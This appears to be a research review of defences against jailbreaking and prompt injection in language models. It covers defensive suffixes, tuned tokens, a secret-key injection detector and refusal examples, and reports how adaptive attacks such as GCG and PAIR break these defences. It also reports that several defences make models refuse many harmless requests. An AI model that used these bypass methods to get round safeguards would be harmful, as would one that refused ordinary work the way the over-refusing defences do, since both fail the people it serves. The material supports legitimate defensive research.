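Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, searched for a 20-token defensive suffix on Llama-2-7B, using 25 harmful requests from AdvBench. The search included three kinds of attack: suffixes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, readable prompts that another language model writes and revises (a method called PAIR), and a fixed set of handwritten prompts. It goes like this:

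1. Add the current defensive suffix to each request.
2. Every 50 steps, generate new attacks with the suffix in place, and keep the one that makes a harmful answer most probable.
3. Improve the suffix by gradient-guided search, keeping the replacement token that makes a refusal most probable.

On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, the suffix cut PAIR's success rate from 82% to 16% on Vicuna and from 50% to 6% on GPT-4, though the search had used neither model. On Vicuna, it cut the success rate of the handwritten prompts only from 79% to 70%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's weak safety training explains this. These prompts may also have been of little use to the search, because Llama-2-7B refused all of them even without a defence.

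HarmBench is a harder test, with a wider range of requests and four attack methods that the search did not include. The table shows success rates in percent, without and with the suffix. The last column averages the paper's results for the four new methods.

| Model | Greedy Coordinate Gradient | PAIR | Four new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 66 → 18 | 50 → 33 | 43 → 32 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 → 7 | 9 → 5 | 4 → 2 |
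| GPT-3.5 | 43 → 9 | 36 → 29 | 21 → 18 |
| GPT-4 | 22 → 9 | 34 → 31 | 15 → 13 |

The suffix clearly carried over to other models, but mainly as a defence against searched suffixes. On HarmBench, it hardly affected the new methods against GPT-4, or even PAIR, whose success rate had fallen by 44 points on JailbreakBench. The requests probably explain much of that difference, since HarmBench includes subjects missing from the search, such as copyright. The two benchmarks also use different automatic judges. A later searched defence, *AlcaTRAz* (2026), edits the characters of the user's message instead of adding a suffix, and a single set of edits reportedly works across all the models tested.

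Zhou and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee that the suffix will work about as well on new requests as on those used in the search. However, they use a version of Hoeffding's inequality that applies to a single string chosen in advance. With 25 requests, a bound that covers every 20-token string the search could have returned allows a gap of about 2 between performance on the search requests and on new ones, so it guarantees nothing.

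The suffix had a fairly small effect on ordinary use. Conversation scores fell from 9.32 to 9.20 out of 10 on GPT-4 and from 6.57 to 5.96 on Vicuna, while scores on exam questions hardly changed. The researchers report no unnecessary refusals, though the models sometimes mentioned the suffix when answering short requests.

The adaptive test of Robust Prompt Optimization ran PAIR and Greedy Coordinate Gradient again with the finished suffix in place. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate rose from 16% to 20% and Greedy Coordinate Gradient's from 0% to 1%. Neither succeeded on Llama-2-7B. But the search for the suffix had already used both methods in the same way, so the test covered only new attacks of those two kinds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) later defeated twelve defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, with a success rate of at least 96% against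 Robust Prompt Optimization.

### Whether ordinary tokens are enough

Searched defences may be weak partly because no short piece of text can defend well. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but a web page or document that the model reads contains instructions from an attacker. The researchers used TextGrad to search for a readable defensive prompt for each of four models. They compared these prompts with five tuned embeddings, which, like OptiPrompt's, need not match any words.

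The next table gives averages over the four models. Usefulness is the percentage of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Defence | Handwritten attacks succeed (%) | Searched attacks succeed (%) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 95 | 29.8 |
| Searched readable prompt | 53 | 69 | 21.4 |
| Tuned embeddings | 2 | 49 | 29.7 |

The readable prompts varied greatly in effectiveness. On Qwen2.5-7B, handwritten attacks worked slightly more often with the prompt than without it. On Llama-3-8B, the prompt stopped all of them, but it also cut the model's usefulness score on a second set of tasks from 50.0 to 1.1, so it seems to have worked largely by preventing useful answers.

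Even the tuned embeddings failed about half the time when the attacker knew them and searched for attacks with them in place. Chen and colleagues attribute the embeddings' advantage over text prompts to the larger space of possible solutions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the tuned embeddings were more than 100 times larger than those of ordinary tokens, so real tokens with the same effect may be almost impossible to find. But the text prompts were found with TextGrad, and a better search method might have found better ones.

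### A detector that has to repeat a secret key

Another defence checks documents for injected instructions before the main model reads them. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate detector model the instruction "Repeat [secret key] once while ignoring the following text", followed by the document. The key is a random string of seven characters. If the detector's answer doesn't contain the key, it has probably followed an instruction in the document, and the system flags the document as contaminated.

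The probe itself does not come from a token search. Its wording is fixed and handwritten, and the key is random. What Liu and colleagues optimize is the detector's weights, which they train to make the model more vulnerable to injected instructions:

training loss = L(key, clean document) − L(key, contaminated document)

The target answer in L is the key, so the training loss is low when the detector repeats the key after a clean document but not after a contaminated one. Token search serves only to simulate the attacker. Between rounds of training, Greedy Coordinate Gradient searches for text that makes the main model obey the injected instruction while the detector still repeats the key.

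On ordinary attacks, the detector missed at most 7% of contaminated documents and wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean ones. The designers then tested an attacker who knew the detector's weights and the wording of the probe, but not the key. The injected task was always to judge whether a text was positive or negative. The table shows the percentage of contaminated documents each detector missed when the main model's task was different from the injected one (averaged over six tasks) and when it was the same.

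| Detector | Different task | Same task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no extra training | 33 | 93 |
| Trained on a simple fixed attack | 28 | 96 |
| DataSentinel | 2 | 87 |

Training against an attacker who responds to the detector therefore helped far more than training on a fixed attack. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of attacks for any of the six injected tasks that differed from the main model's task. It failed when the two tasks were the same, because the attacker could then change the main model's judgement with misleading text alone, which contains no instruction for the detector to obey.

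If users put their own harmless instructions in a document, the detector may also mistake these instructions for an attack, so its low rate of false alarms applies only to documents without instructions.

### Moving an example of refusal between models

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, studied when a defence optimized on one model works on another. Their defence is a single example of an assistant refusing a harmful request, placed before the user's request. For each of 23 models, they tried 220 such examples on 99 attacks and kept the one that reduced successful attacks most. They then tested the chosen examples on other models against 550 attacks.

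They also measured how differently the models behave. They gave every model the same prompts, turned the answers into embeddings and calculated the distance between each pair of models:

distance between models i and j = √[ (1/m) · Σ |μᵢ(q) − μⱼ(q)|² ]

Here μᵢ(q) is the average embedding of model i's answers to prompt q, and the sum runs over m prompts. An example chosen on one model helped another model less when the two behaved more differently.

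Taking the example from the most similar model cut the attack success rate by 32.7 points, compared with 28.6 points for an example from a model by the same company. Any answer without a refusal phrase was counted as a successful attack here. When a language model judged the answers instead, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points, so the advantage was only 0.9 points. Choosing examples on three representative models gave at least 93% of the benefit of using all 23.

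Matching models by behaviour may be unnecessary. Helm and colleagues gave every chosen example to 15 models, and the best single example did as well as matching, though they could identify it only after testing all the examples.

The examples also seem to make models refuse more requests of all kinds. With their own best examples, the models answered 41% of harmless requests, down from 73%. On fresh attacks, harmful answers fell by about as much as answers to harmless requests. The study used a fixed set of attacks, so it didn't test whether the examples would work against someone trying to get around them.

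### Whether a defence still makes attacks more expensive

A defence that a determined attacker can beat may still deter people with less time or money. Bayoumi and colleagues claim only this for their own defence, which they designed to make attacks require more effort, not to make them impossible. The twelve defeats do not refute this claim, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break.

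*TRACE* (2026) defines a way to measure this cost:

cost per success = average effort per request / share of requests on which the attack succeeds

Dividing the result by the same figure for an undefended model shows how many times as much effort an attack takes against the defended model. The next table applies this to a defence that Bayoumi and colleagues built by combining their two handwritten prompts with a check in which the model reviews its own answer. Effort is the number of attempts, up to ten per request. The ranges cover every number of attempts the successful attacks could have taken.

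| Model | Success without defence (%) | Success with defence (%) | Cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.7 | 11.7 | 3.6–7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 45.0 | 1.0–5.0 |

So the defence made attacks on Llama, and probably on Qwen, take more effort, but they had taken very little to begin with. Attacking one request took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card, which suggests that a success against the defended Llama would take less than an hour on average. Most of the gain from extra attempts also didn't depend on seeing the model's replies. On 100 requests to the defended Qwen, an attacker who never saw the replies succeeded on 41, compared with 48 for one who did.

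The cost of finding an attack also matters less if the attacker can reuse it cheaply, so *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollars needed to find one that works on a large share of requests about a subject. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that an attacker can search on one model and use the result on another for a fraction of the computing. However, only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen also worked when Bayoumi and colleagues replayed them once on Llama with the same defence, although Llama was harder to attack in the first place.

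Finding a defensive suffix took Zhou and colleagues about an eighth of the computing needed to find an attacking one. But *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) finds that defences against such attacks can substantially increase refusals of harmless requests, worsen performance and make models more expensive to run.

A stronger defence can also refuse more harmless prompts for each attack it stops. Bayoumi and colleagues found that, on Qwen, the safety reminder lowered the adaptive attacker's success rate by 11.7 points for each extra point of wrongly refused harmless prompts. The combined defence lowered it by only 2.9 points for each extra point. They used harmless prompts that were meant to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would encounter fewer refusals.
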